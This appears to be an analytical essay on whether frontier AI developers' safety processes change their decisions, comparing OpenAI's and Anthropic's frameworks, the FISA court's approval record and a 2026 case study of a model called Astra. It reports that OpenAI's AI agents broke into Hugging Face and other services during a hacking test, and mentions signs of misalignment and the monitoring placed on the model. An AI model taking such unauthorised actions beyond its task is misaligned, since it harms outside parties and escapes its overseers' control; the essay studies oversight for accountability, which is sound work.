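# Showing that an AI developer's safety process can change its decisions

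## What a developer's safety process decides, and what it would mean for it to bind

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build AI models that can write software, carry out long tasks and answer expert questions in biology or computer security. People can misuse some of these abilities to cause harm, and a model that acts on its own can cause harm nobody intended. Before a developer releases a new model, its staff usually test for such abilities, review the results and decide what protections the model needs. The tests, reviews, rules and decision rights make up the developer's safety process. The developer describes this process in a published document called its safety framework.

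Two of the best-known safety frameworks are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. Both began as voluntary documents. California and the European Union have since passed laws that require something similar, and OpenAI wrote a separate compliance document for them in May 2026. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

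An outsider can read a developer's safety framework and, after a launch, usually a summary of the test results, but neither shows whether the process changed any decisions. A company that had fixed its launch date months earlier could run every test, file every report and still launch on that date. Better evidence would be a decision that differed from what the company's leaders had intended. To recognise one, a reader needs to know which decisions the process covers and who makes them.

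### Who tests, who recommends, who decides

At OpenAI, staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from several departments. The group can conclude that the model has reached a dangerous level of ability, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper study, such as trials with outside experts. If the model has reached such a level, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and how well they work. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the protections, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different terms of release.

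The group's role in all of this is advisory. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and may act without the group. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster". The company's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the chief executive's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

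Who does the testing is less settled. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. In a statement to the technology site TNW, OpenAI said that it had not disbanded the team and that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

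Anthropic organises its process around a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each launch. The report covers all the models the company has released, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and the company then gathers internal and usually external comments on its weak points. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

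Anthropic has no real counterpart to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's group makes a recommendation that the chief executive can accept or reject, whereas Anthropic's procedure produces a draft and comments that the drafters may use to improve it. In the February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promised that the comments would come from "separate internal reviewers", but the July version has no such wording. Anthropic called its April revision, which touched on how it uses these comments, mostly a clarification. That may be right about daily practice, but the change leaves outsiders with less to check, because a named reviewer's verdict is easier to compare with the final decision than a round of feedback is.

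### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

The more demanding parts of a safety process are usually triggered by a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. The developer makes an if-then commitment that if a model reaches this level, it will take specified measures before the next step. In some frameworks, the required measure is a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, lists among those elements a commitment to stop development when a dangerous ability appears before the protections are ready.

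OpenAI's rules for hacking ability are a good example because the company has had to use them. The rules define two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if, among other things, it can automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must then have security controls around the model, protections against misuse before outside release, and protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a stated goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that a Critical model requires.

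OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group uses judgement to decide both whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI sets scores in advance for its automated tests, but treats them as indications, and the group weighs all the evidence before it decides that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

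Anthropic's first policy had the same if-then structure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy included a promise to pause if the required safeguards were not ready, which the company dropped in February 2026. The current version still has thresholds, but Anthropic now pairs each one with a plan for the company itself and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

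### One model, from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model the company has rated Critical for hacking ability. The last weeks before its launch included every stage at which a safety process can affect the developer's decisions.

The first decision is whether to continue training. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause included some of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI paused one large training run for longer and restarted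 it on 28 August.

Few formal rules cover model development. At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls around a model in training, but it requires the full safeguards to be sufficient during development only at the Critical level. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still working on a framework for this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for approving development decisions. Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors: when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and when every rival at that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe. In other situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider"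 a pause.

A safety process can also govern internal use, which begins well before public release. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing any internal work with the model that fell short of new security controls. It also placed Astra under automatic monitoring. When the monitors raise a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This gives on-call staff, who rank far below the chief executive, a decision right as well.

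Anthropic can decide to use a model internally before it publishes an account of that use. It publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has analysed publicly. Later Risk Reports look back at decisions to use such models that no earlier report had covered.

Limited release and general release are separate decisions, though outsiders often see only the second. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). It said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections, and it planned to open the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first. Two days later, Astra went to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers and software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era,"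 OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Under OpenAI's framework, restricting access can count as a safeguard, on the argument that the people with access will not misuse the model. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend a restricted release instead of a full one. If OpenAI later changes the terms of release significantly and the earlier reports no longer fit, the framework applies again. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on both limited and general release.

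In its three posts before the launch, OpenAI did not name who recommended or approved the pauses. The framework sets out the formal rights, but it does not show whether, in August 2026, the Safety Advisory Group advised a pause and the chief executive agreed, or the chief executive acted first and the group had little to add.

### What "binding" means

A safety process is binding if, in at least some cases, it leads the developer to act differently than its leaders would otherwise have chosen. This is a counterfactual claim, meaning that it concerns what would have happened without the process. An invented case shows why such a claim is hard to check from the paperwork.

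Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March with no filter on chemistry questions. Its testers find nothing alarming, its reviewers approve, and the company releases the model as planned.

Suppose instead that the testers find the model gives usable help with a nerve agent. The reviewers recommend a filter. The chief executive wants to release the model without one but gives way, and it comes out on 20 March with the filter.

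In a third version, the testers make the same finding and the reviewers make the same recommendation, but the product team has already built the filter in January because a large customer insisted on it, and the real launch date has long been 20 March. The process changed something only in the second version, but the files from both could look exactly the same, with a worrying test result, a recommendation, a filter and a launch on 20 March.

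A safety process changed a decision if the developer would have acted differently without it. The public can often see what the developer did, but almost never what it would have done without the process.

B must be the world without the whole process, not just the world without one particular meeting. Engineers who build a filter in January because they know the reviewers will ask for it have responded to the process, even if the review in February changes nothing. OpenAI's framework provides for such early work. Staff are to start on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

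A safety process can bind a developer even when the chief executive has the final say. A test result can change the executive's mind, a written objection can be awkward to ignore, and a board can step in. But if the process never changes a decision in any of these ways, it only informs people who do what they had already planned. Even a process that binds doesn't guarantee safety, because it can change many decisions and still miss the danger that matters.

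### The kinds of event a record can hold

A changed decision may take the form of a delay, a block or a required safeguard. A delay means that a training run, an internal use or a launch happens later than planned. A block is a decision not to release or use a model, or a version of it, as planned. A required safeguard is a protection that must be in place before a step may go ahead. Each of these is an intervention only if the safety process caused it, since launches are also delayed for other reasons, such as unfinished software.

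Astra's two-week training pause was a delay, and the new monitoring was a required safeguard. The cause of the pause is less clear-cut than that of the 7 August restrictions, which came directly from test results and a threshold written down the year before. The pause followed a break-in rather than a scheduled review.

A skipped review occurs when the developer takes a step without the review its own rules require. It matters even when nothing bad results, because a process cannot change a decision that is never submitted to it.

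People use "override" for opposite things. Strictly, an override is a decision by someone senior that reverses a recommendation of the safety reviewers. A chief executive who stops a launch that the product team wants is overruling the product team, which is a block. Even an override of the reviewers can run in either direction. If the executive releases a model after the reviewers advised waiting, that is evidence that the process did not bind in that case. If the executive holds back a model that the reviewers cleared, that suggests cautious leaders but tells an outsider little about the process. A company that reports "four overrides this year" therefore tells its readers almost nothing unless it also gives the direction of each.

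An override towards release is still partly encouraging, because it means the reviewers recommended something the executive did not want. If they wrote the recommendation down before the decision, the log shows that they reached their own view. A log with no overrides could mean either that leaders always follow the reviewers' advice or that reviewers recommend only what leaders have already chosen. OpenAI's procedure could produce a log of overrides, since the company undertakes to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Anthropic would first have to record a separate recommendation. Under its current procedure, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide together, and the final approval alone would not show whether one had given way to the other.

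## How much an intervention, or the absence of one, tells an observer

An outsider reading a developer's safety record has to infer what kind of process produced it. Binding and non-binding processes can both produce a delayed launch or a year with no delays. Either outcome is evidence only to the extent that one kind of process would produce it more often than the other. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

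Suppose that a binding process would produce a certain record 60% of the time and a non-binding process would produce it 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 3, so an observer who sees the record should multiply their prior odds (the odds they gave beforehand) that the process is binding by 3. Someone who began at 1 to 1, a probability of 50%, should move to 3 to 1, or 75%. A sceptic who began at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, should move to 3 to 9, or 25%. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower them.

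### Twenty reviews without an intervention

Suppose a developer has completed 20 reviews, none of which led to a delay, a block or a required safeguard. If a binding process would intervene in 10% of reviews and a non-binding process never would, the chance of this record is 0.9^20, or about 12%, under the binding process and 100% under the non-binding one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.12, and an observer who started at even odds should now put the probability that the process is binding at 0.12 / 1.12, or about 11%. An observer who started at 80% should drop to about 33%.

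This result depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, which no outsider knows. Suppose instead that only 2% of reviews are hard cases, meaning ones that give a binding process a reason to intervene, and that the process catches all of them. The chance of 20 reviews without an intervention is then 0.98^20, or about 67%, and an observer who started at even odds ends with about a 40% probability that the process is binding. The record that was strong evidence against the process at 10% is weak evidence at 2%.

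The arithmetic also assumes that the reviews are independent. Twenty reviews of small updates to the same model are closer to one independent review than to 20, so if none of them led to an intervention, that should change an observer's view much less.

An observer can also work out which intervention rates the record makes implausible, without choosing a rate in advance. If the true rate were p, the chance of no interventions in 20 reviews would be (1 − p)^20. This falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so 14% is the 95% upper bound. The Rule of Three approximates this bound as roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, here 15%. Twenty reviews without an intervention are thus compatible with a process that never intervenes and with one that intervenes in 10% of reviews.

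The bound depends partly on the statistician's starting assumptions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) examined this problem in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, which covers estimating a rate from a count of zero. When they assumed that every rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely, they got an upper bound of 13.3% for 20 trials. Other assumptions that statisticians also regard as neutral gave much lower bounds, in the extreme case almost zero. They advise using what one knows about the subject instead of pretending to know nothing. For a safety process, the most useful thing to know is how dangerous the reviewed models were.

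### Twenty reviews with an intervention

A non-binding safety process can also appear to have led to an intervention if the company credits it with a delay or a filter that had another cause.

Suppose a non-binding process appears to intervene in 2% of reviews and a binding process intervenes in 10%. Over 20 reviews, the chance of at least one apparent intervention is about 33% for the non-binding process and about 88% for the binding one. The likelihood ratio is only about 2.6, which would raise an observer's confidence that the process is binding from 50% to about 73%. A developer that says its reviews have changed launches, but gives no numbers, has offered evidence of about this strength.

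An exact count of interventions is more informative, provided that the developer also publishes the number of decisions it reviewed. The table uses the same rates for a developer that reports exactly one intervention.

| Reviews completed | Chance of exactly one, binding process | Chance of exactly one, non-binding process | Likelihood ratio | Probability of binding, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
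| 5 | 33% | 9% | 3.6 | 78% |
| 20 | 27% | 27% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 50 | 3% | 37% | 0.08 | 7% |

Suppose a binding process intervenes in 10% of reviews on average and a non-binding process in 2%. One intervention in five reviews is then decent evidence that the process binds. One in 20 reviews is not evidence either way, because both kinds of process are about equally likely to produce exactly one. One in 50 is evidence against a binding process, which would have intervened about five times. So if a company announces one delay without saying how many reviews it held, readers can't tell whether to be reassured or worried. The count may also be too low if the company has not disclosed every intervention.

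Some events are also much harder than others to produce by accident or for show. Suppose one kind of event occurs in 1% of reviews under a binding process and 0.1% under a non-binding one. Most binding processes would have no such event after 20 reviews, but if one did occur, the likelihood ratio would be about 9, far higher than the 2.6 from the more common and more ambiguous kind. Cancelling a finished model at great expense might be such an event, but a two-week launch delay usually isn't.

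### Innocent reasons for an empty record

A developer with no interventions to report may have had no hard cases. This is the easiest explanation to check, because the test results bear on it directly. If all 20 models scored far below every capability threshold, a binding process would have had no reason to act, so the empty record is not evidence for or against one. If instead five of the 20 came close to a threshold or crossed it, and a binding process would have intervened in half of such cases, the chance that it would let all five through is 0.5^5, or about 3%. The empty record is then stronger evidence against a binding process than it was in the original example.

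A company can, however, avoid hard cases by setting its thresholds so high that no model will reach them, so the test results need to come with an argument that the thresholds are in the right place. A developer could also test its process before it has a dangerous model, by running a drill in which someone submits a realistic proposal with a serious flaw, without warning the reviewers, and records what they do. If the reviewers approve the proposal, they have failed in a case where everyone can agree on the right answer.

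Teams may also fix problems before the review. Economists who study competition law have long considered this kind of effect, because an authority that deters companies from forming cartels will have few to prosecute. The Centre for Competition Policy (2017) pointed out that a perfect enforcement regime would deter every cartel, so its direct impact would be zero. Cameron, writing about the American president's veto power, described a "silent tempering" of bills that Congress expects the president to reject, which does not show up in a count of vetoes.

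Researchers have tried to measure this hidden effect by asking the people who prepare the proposals. The Centre for Competition Policy cited surveys for the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition authority, which suggested that the authority deterred between 5 and 28 cartels for each one it uncovered. A VoxEU column described a 2007 survey of legal professionals, which found that companies abandoned or altered about five mergers for every one that the British authorities blocked or modified. The true ratio may be higher, since the survey missed companies that changed course without outside legal advice. But lawyers have some reason to overstate how often their advice mattered, and the wide range of the cartel estimates shows how rough such figures are.

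An AI developer could survey its own product teams in the same way, preferably through an outsider and with a promise of anonymity. It could also keep dated versions of each release plan. If the safety process changes decisions by correcting plans early, the plan that reaches the reviewers will differ from the first draft, and notes from the time will link the changes to the safety rules. If the reviewers simply approve whatever they are given, the plan will either stay the same from draft to launch or change for reasons such as cost and customer demand. Anthropic made an early correction in 2025, when it put stronger safeguards on a model before it had established that the model needed them.

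Finally, a team may withdraw a proposal before anyone formally rejects it. If a product manager drops an idea after hearing informally that the reviewers will object, a log that begins at formal submission won't record it. The developer can fix this by starting the log when someone first raises a proposal and recording the reason for each withdrawal. If the safety process were a rubber stamp, teams would still withdraw proposals, but very few would do so after a safety reviewer objected.

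All three explanations lower the number of interventions an observer should expect from a binding process. At best they bring the likelihood ratio up to 1. If a developer's teams really do correct everything in advance, its empty record is not evidence for or against a binding process, because a rubber stamp would have produced the same record. The developer may well be right that its reviewers have nothing to object to because its teams are so careful, but it needs evidence other than the absence of objections to support that claim.

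Most of the evidence that would establish whether a safety process can change a company's decisions is inside the company, in draft plans, messages and withdrawn proposals. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether AI companies follow their own frameworks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that meaningful assurance requires independent access to non-public technical and organisational information. If a careful company and a careless one would be equally likely to publish the same record, reading it more closely won't help an observer tell them apart.

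### A court that approves almost everything

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a useful comparison because the public has seen both how rarely it denied requests and some of what lay behind that record. The court rules in secret on the US government's requests to spy on suspected foreign agents, and it normally hears only from the government. Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (2014), counted 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, of which the judges denied 11. Many critics took this 99.97% approval rate as proof that the court did nothing.

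The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, answered in two letters to the Senate. In his July letter, Walton (2013) wrote that the government normally submits a proposed application at least a week before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff reads it, often phones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge forms a preliminary view, and the staff lawyer passes it on to the government. The government can then add information, ask for a hearing, or change or drop the request. The published approval rate covered only the final applications that came out of this process.

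The court had only just begun to count how often its questions led to changes. In October, Walton reported the first results. Between 1 July and 30 September 2013, the court's inquiry or action led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, either to the information the government provided or to the powers it received. The figure excluded corrections of typing errors. Walton thought the three months were typical but promised to keep counting. He also cautioned that it can be "a judgment call" whether a change is substantial and whether the court alone caused it. Anyone who counts a safety team's interventions will face the same difficulty.

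The official statistics for the same year give a very different impression. Lin (2015), in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, cited figures showing that the court denied none of the 1,588 surveillance requests in 2013 and modified 34, about 2%. Lin doubted both popular explanations, that the court was a rubber stamp and that government lawyers were simply meticulous. He guessed that the lawyers got informal feedback on their drafts before submitting them, as people in most organisations do.

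A 2015 law made the courts publish a fuller count, which starts from the proposed applications. A report by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives both counts for 2025. The court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance and modified eight of them, about 3%. It received 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches, of which it modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright, a total of 100, or 39%. Both counts cover the same court, the same year and mostly the same cases, but the intervention rate is about twelve times higher in the fuller count because it starts earlier.

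Clarke argued that the approval rate is high because the government has little reason to submit a request that will fail. Applications take time and put its reputation at risk, and it can predict the rulings. After 33,900 requests, its lawyers know what the judges want, and in uncertain cases the court signals its view in advance. As a check, Clarke looked at other proceedings in which a judge hears only one side. Between 1968 and 2012, courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for search warrants that delay notice to the target. Clarke concluded that a one-sided process with predictable rules will have a lopsided approval rate whether or not the judges are strict. Clarke conceded that all these courts may be rubber stamps, but even then the approval rate can't show which of them is worse than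 the others.

This explanation fits an AI developer only in part. Product teams deal with the same reviewers at each launch and can ask them informally what will pass. But a developer has reviewed far fewer than 33,900 models, its thresholds are a few years old at most, and reviewers use considerable judgement in applying them. Teams should therefore guess wrong fairly often, and some of those bad guesses should reach formal review. This makes a long record with no interventions harder to excuse at an AI company than at the surveillance court. The court is also independent of the agencies that come before it, whereas OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the group that reviews its models.

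#### Were the changes minor?

The main objection to Walton's figure is that the changes may have been small. Vladeck (2013), in *Two FISA Data Questions for Joel Brenner*, contrasted a request for more information about privacy procedures with a real cut in the scope of the surveillance. Both would count as substantive, and the letter didn't show how much of the 24.4% was of each kind. Vladeck didn't think the court was a rubber stamp, but he argued that its oversight could still fall well short of vigorous. He also noted that defendants can challenge an ordinary warrant in a later trial, while nobody had tested the surveillance court's orders in a comparable way.

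The fuller count resolves some of this. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, in its report for 2024, listed what qualifies as a substantive modification, including a new duty to report back to the court, a shorter authorisation and a change to the description of the target. These vary considerably in importance, so Vladeck's objection still applies to the modifications. But the office lists partial denials separately, where the court refused some of the targets, places or methods that the government requested. It also counts a proposal as denied if the government withdrew it after learning that the court would not grant it. In 2025 there were 18 partial or full denials among the 257 proposals, or 7%. In each of them the government was refused something it wanted, so 7% is a reasonable minimum for the share of cases in which the court made a serious difference.

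The newer count is also stricter than Walton's because it includes changes to the orders that the government drafts for the court to sign, but not cases where the judges' questions only led the government to add facts to its application. The 24.4% and the 39% therefore cannot be compared to show a trend, though both are far higher than the final applications alone would suggest.

Insiders' assurances are much weaker evidence than either number. In March, MLex (2026) reported that a former chief judge of the court had again denied that it was a rubber stamp and said its judges frequently push back. This is probably right, but a former judge of a much weaker court might well say the same, so the likelihood ratio of the statement is close to 1. The same is true of an AI executive's statement that the company takes its safety reviews very seriously.

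### Why a high rate of intervention is not simply better

More interventions are not always better, even if an empty record is usually bad news. The intervention rate depends on both the share of proposals that reach the reviewers with a serious problem and the share of those problems that the reviewers catch. Suppose 10% of proposals at one company arrive with a serious problem and the reviewers catch every one. At a second company, 40% arrive with a serious problem and the reviewers catch a quarter of them. Both companies have an intervention rate of 10%, but at the second, 30% of proposals go ahead with a serious problem that the reviewers missed.

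The surveillance court's figures have this ambiguity. In 2024 the court modified or partly denied 79 of 308 proposals for electronic surveillance or physical searches, about 26%, and in 2025 the share it changed or denied rose to 39%. These totals don't show whether the judges became stricter or the government's drafts became worse. A falling rate would also be ambiguous, since teams may have learned what the reviewers want, or the reviewers may have grown tired of asking for changes.

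Developers can also inflate the number of interventions. A product team that has already built a filter could leave it out of the proposal so that the reviewers can "require" it. A company could log every routine request for another test as an intervention. Developers are more tempted to do this when outsiders give more credit for a high count. A review that delays many harmless launches also causes problems, such as staff looking for ways around it.

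A better record would give the severity of each intervention and describe the plan before and after it. It would also include a check of proposals that went through unchanged, because any problems the process missed would be among them. For the surveillance court, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General made such a check by examining 29 applications relating to "U.S. persons", a legal term that mainly covers citizens and lawful permanent residents. The court had approved all 29 between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. The Justice Department then reviewed the same applications and told the court about 209 errors, four of which it considered material. The inspector general found more than 200 further statements that lacked adequate support in the FBI's files, although the FBI later located the support elsewhere.

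Walton had described a court whose staff questioned the government every day and changed about a quarter of what it submitted. The errors still got through, partly because the judges relied on the FBI for the facts. Reviewers at an AI company are in a similar position when the test results come from colleagues who built the model or want to launch it. They can send back many proposals and still approve a dangerous one if the tests missed the danger.

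## Telling a safety delay from an ordinary delay

A count of interventions is useful only if every event counted was an intervention, and delays are the hardest events to classify. Bugs, scarce computing power and rivals' announcements often delay launches. When a company says it delayed a launch for safety, that may be the only reason or just the most flattering of several.

A launch delay alone is weak evidence that the safety process caused it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that out of 100 launches, 40 are delayed for ordinary reasons and 10 because of the safety process. An observer who knows only that a launch was delayed should put the probability of a safety cause at 10 in 50, or 20%. But suppose that 8 of the 10 safety delays began with a worrying test result and ended with a new protection against the same danger, while only 4 of the 40 ordinary delays did. For a delay with this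 history, the probability of a safety cause is 8 in 12, or 67%.

### Six questions about a delay

To reconstruct the history of a delay, an observer can ask six questions:

1. Did the company have a dated plan before the delay?
2. What finding triggered the delay?
3. Did a written rule require it?
4. What did it cost?
5. What changed before the launch?
6. Would engineering, competition, regulation or publicity explain the delay as well?

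A delay can only be measured against a planned date. The best evidence is a date that the company gave to the public, its customers or its own staff before the trouble began. A date that first appears in the announcement of the delay is weaker evidence, because the company could have picked one that makes the wait look longer. Sometimes a launch in another country supplies the date. GovAI, for example, has studied AI releases that reached the EU and the UK late and assigned causes to the delays. If a product is already on sale in the United States, unfinished software is unlikely to explain its absence in France, and the delay can be counted from the American launch. When a launch is delayed worldwide, there is no earlier launch to compare it with.

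The finding may be a test result, an accident or an expert's warning. It should come before the decision to wait, and preferably be recorded in a dated document. The order of events can rule out a cause. For example, a company that began a project in April was not responding to an accident in July.

A written rule matters because the company committed to it before knowing what it would have to sacrifice. Leaders who slow down without one may be sincere, but whether the company delays again depends on who its leaders are and what they think at the time. A delay made without a written rule is also weaker evidence that the safety process is binding.

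A company whose safety process never changes its decisions can still announce a delay that loses it nothing. It has much less reason to give up revenue or its lead over rivals, so a delay that sacrifices either is more convincing evidence that the process affected the decision. Such losses don't show that safety caused the delay, though, because a launch delayed by bugs can lead to them too.

If a dangerous finding caused the delay, the company should use the time to deal with that danger, and the delay should end when the work is done. Extra testing may find nothing and leave the model unchanged, but then the company should be able to publish the tests.

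Finally, a delay may have a second cause that would have produced some or all of it anyway. Suppose a launch is 20 days late because a new safety filter took 20 days to build, but engineers also needed the first 12 of those days to fix an unrelated fault. Without the filter, the launch would still have been 12 days late, so the safety process caused only eight days of delay. If the fault had also taken 20 days to fix, the safety process would have caused no delay, even though every document about the filter would be genuine.

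### Astra had no public launch date

OpenAI published more about Astra's delay than developers usually do, but it had never announced a launch date. When the company disclosed on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the release timing was unclear and that the pause could push it back. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration that it planned to delay the release, so the company presumably had some date in mind. Eleven days later, 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that OpenAI's executives still gave no estimate of how much delay the new procedures would cause.

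OpenAI reached its finding on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of test results, and released Astra on 3 September, so the finding can't have delayed the launch by more than four weeks. If the product team had been aiming for 13 August, the launch was three weeks late. If it had been aiming for 3 September all along, the launch was on time, and the schedule already had room for the new security work. OpenAI has published nothing that rules out either possibility.

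This uncertainty applies only to the launch. Outsiders can be much more confident that OpenAI interrupted work on the model, because the company described which activities stopped and the conditions for resuming them.

### What the accident caused

OpenAI slowed its work that summer because of Astra's results on hacking evaluations and the break-in at Hugging Face. Its 18 August post presented the two reasons together, but they had different consequences.

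Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could restart. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was also mainly a response to the break-in. On 1 September, OpenAI said it had paused the training after the break-in to harden its infrastructure, with better isolation, wider monitoring and stronger alignment training.

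The order of events supports this explanation. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios reported that he spoke earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, so the slowdown had begun before OpenAI reached its finding about Astra.

OpenAI's other explanations were less clear. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that no single decisive event had led to the slowdown and pointed to a series of research observations, including signs of misalignment in several models (杨). Both statements may be true of the whole programme of security work, which went well beyond repairs, but they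 are hard to apply to the two-week pause, which OpenAI later described as a response to the accident.

OpenAI has not pointed to any written rule that required this pause, and it said its new approach goes beyond the current Preparedness Framework. The accident also exposed a gap in the existing process, under which OpenAI monitored the work it considered most dangerous but not every training run and test that used tools. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had the means to catch the behaviour but did not apply them to this test because it underestimated the system.

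So the two-week pause was a real safety delay, but it is weak evidence of a binding safety process. The agents had compromised Hugging Face and four other services, and almost any company would stop and fix its systems after that, if only for fear of lawsuits and a second break-in. In the terms of the previous section, the likelihood ratio is not far above 1.

### What the framework caused

The restrictions on internal work with Astra that followed the 6 August finding are better evidence. The finding was based on internal evaluations and expert assessments of abilities that OpenAI had included in its definition of the Critical level long before testing the model.

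The framework may not have strictly required these restrictions. It requires OpenAI to halt development once a model reaches the Critical level, and on 7 August OpenAI said only that it could not rule that level out. To its credit, OpenAI acted before the formal trigger, but it did not fully halt development, since work that met the new controls continued. By the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it had already judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, so the public never saw it declare a model Critical and then stop all development. OpenAI treated a probably Critical model as if the rule partly applied. A sensible reviewer might well read the rule that way, but this reading leaves the company a good deal of discretion.

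OpenAI held a large training run until 28 August, but the run was for later versions of Astra, so the hold did not directly delay the model released on 3 September. People outside OpenAI also can't tell how long the hold lasted, because it is unclear whether the run had already started. On 18 August, OpenAI called it the company's largest *planned* reinforcement learning run, but two weeks later wrote that it had *restarted* the run. The delay began either on the day OpenAI stopped the run, if it was already under way, or on the planned start date, which OpenAI has never given.

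Both the accident and the Astra finding seem to have contributed to this longer hold. OpenAI wanted stronger evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended, and it was still setting higher standards for the training environment.

| What OpenAI held back | Main cause | Did a written rule require it? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Accident | None that OpenAI has cited | Varied; some access returned fairly quickly |
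| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Accident | None that OpenAI has cited | Two weeks |
| Astra work without the new security controls | Finding of 6 August | Partly; OpenAI acted before a firm Critical rating | Varied by job |
| Largest reinforcement learning run, for later versions of Astra | Both | Unclear; the new standards went beyond the framework | Until 28 August, start unknown |
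| Astra's launch | Mainly the finding, perhaps also the accident | Yes, sufficient safeguards before release | Unknown; the finding explains four weeks at most |

### Cost, changes and other explanations

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published little that would let anyone check how much. It estimated that monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of the model use being monitored. Forlini reported that experts told Fortune the computing cost of investigating the break-in was probably between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of the delay, which would include lost sales but would be lower to the extent that OpenAI could use the chips for something else. OpenAI did move a lot of computing power and many researchers to alignment and monitoring while the training was on hold.

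Axios noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out. A delay of a few weeks can matter when competition is this close, and OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to hold back a finished model.

The changes before the launch fit OpenAI's stated reasons well. The company strengthened Astra's protections against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, the two dangers it had named. Training also resumed gradually. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and on 1 September the company was still holding back some small experimental runs. A company that paused mainly for show would more likely have restarted everything on the same day.

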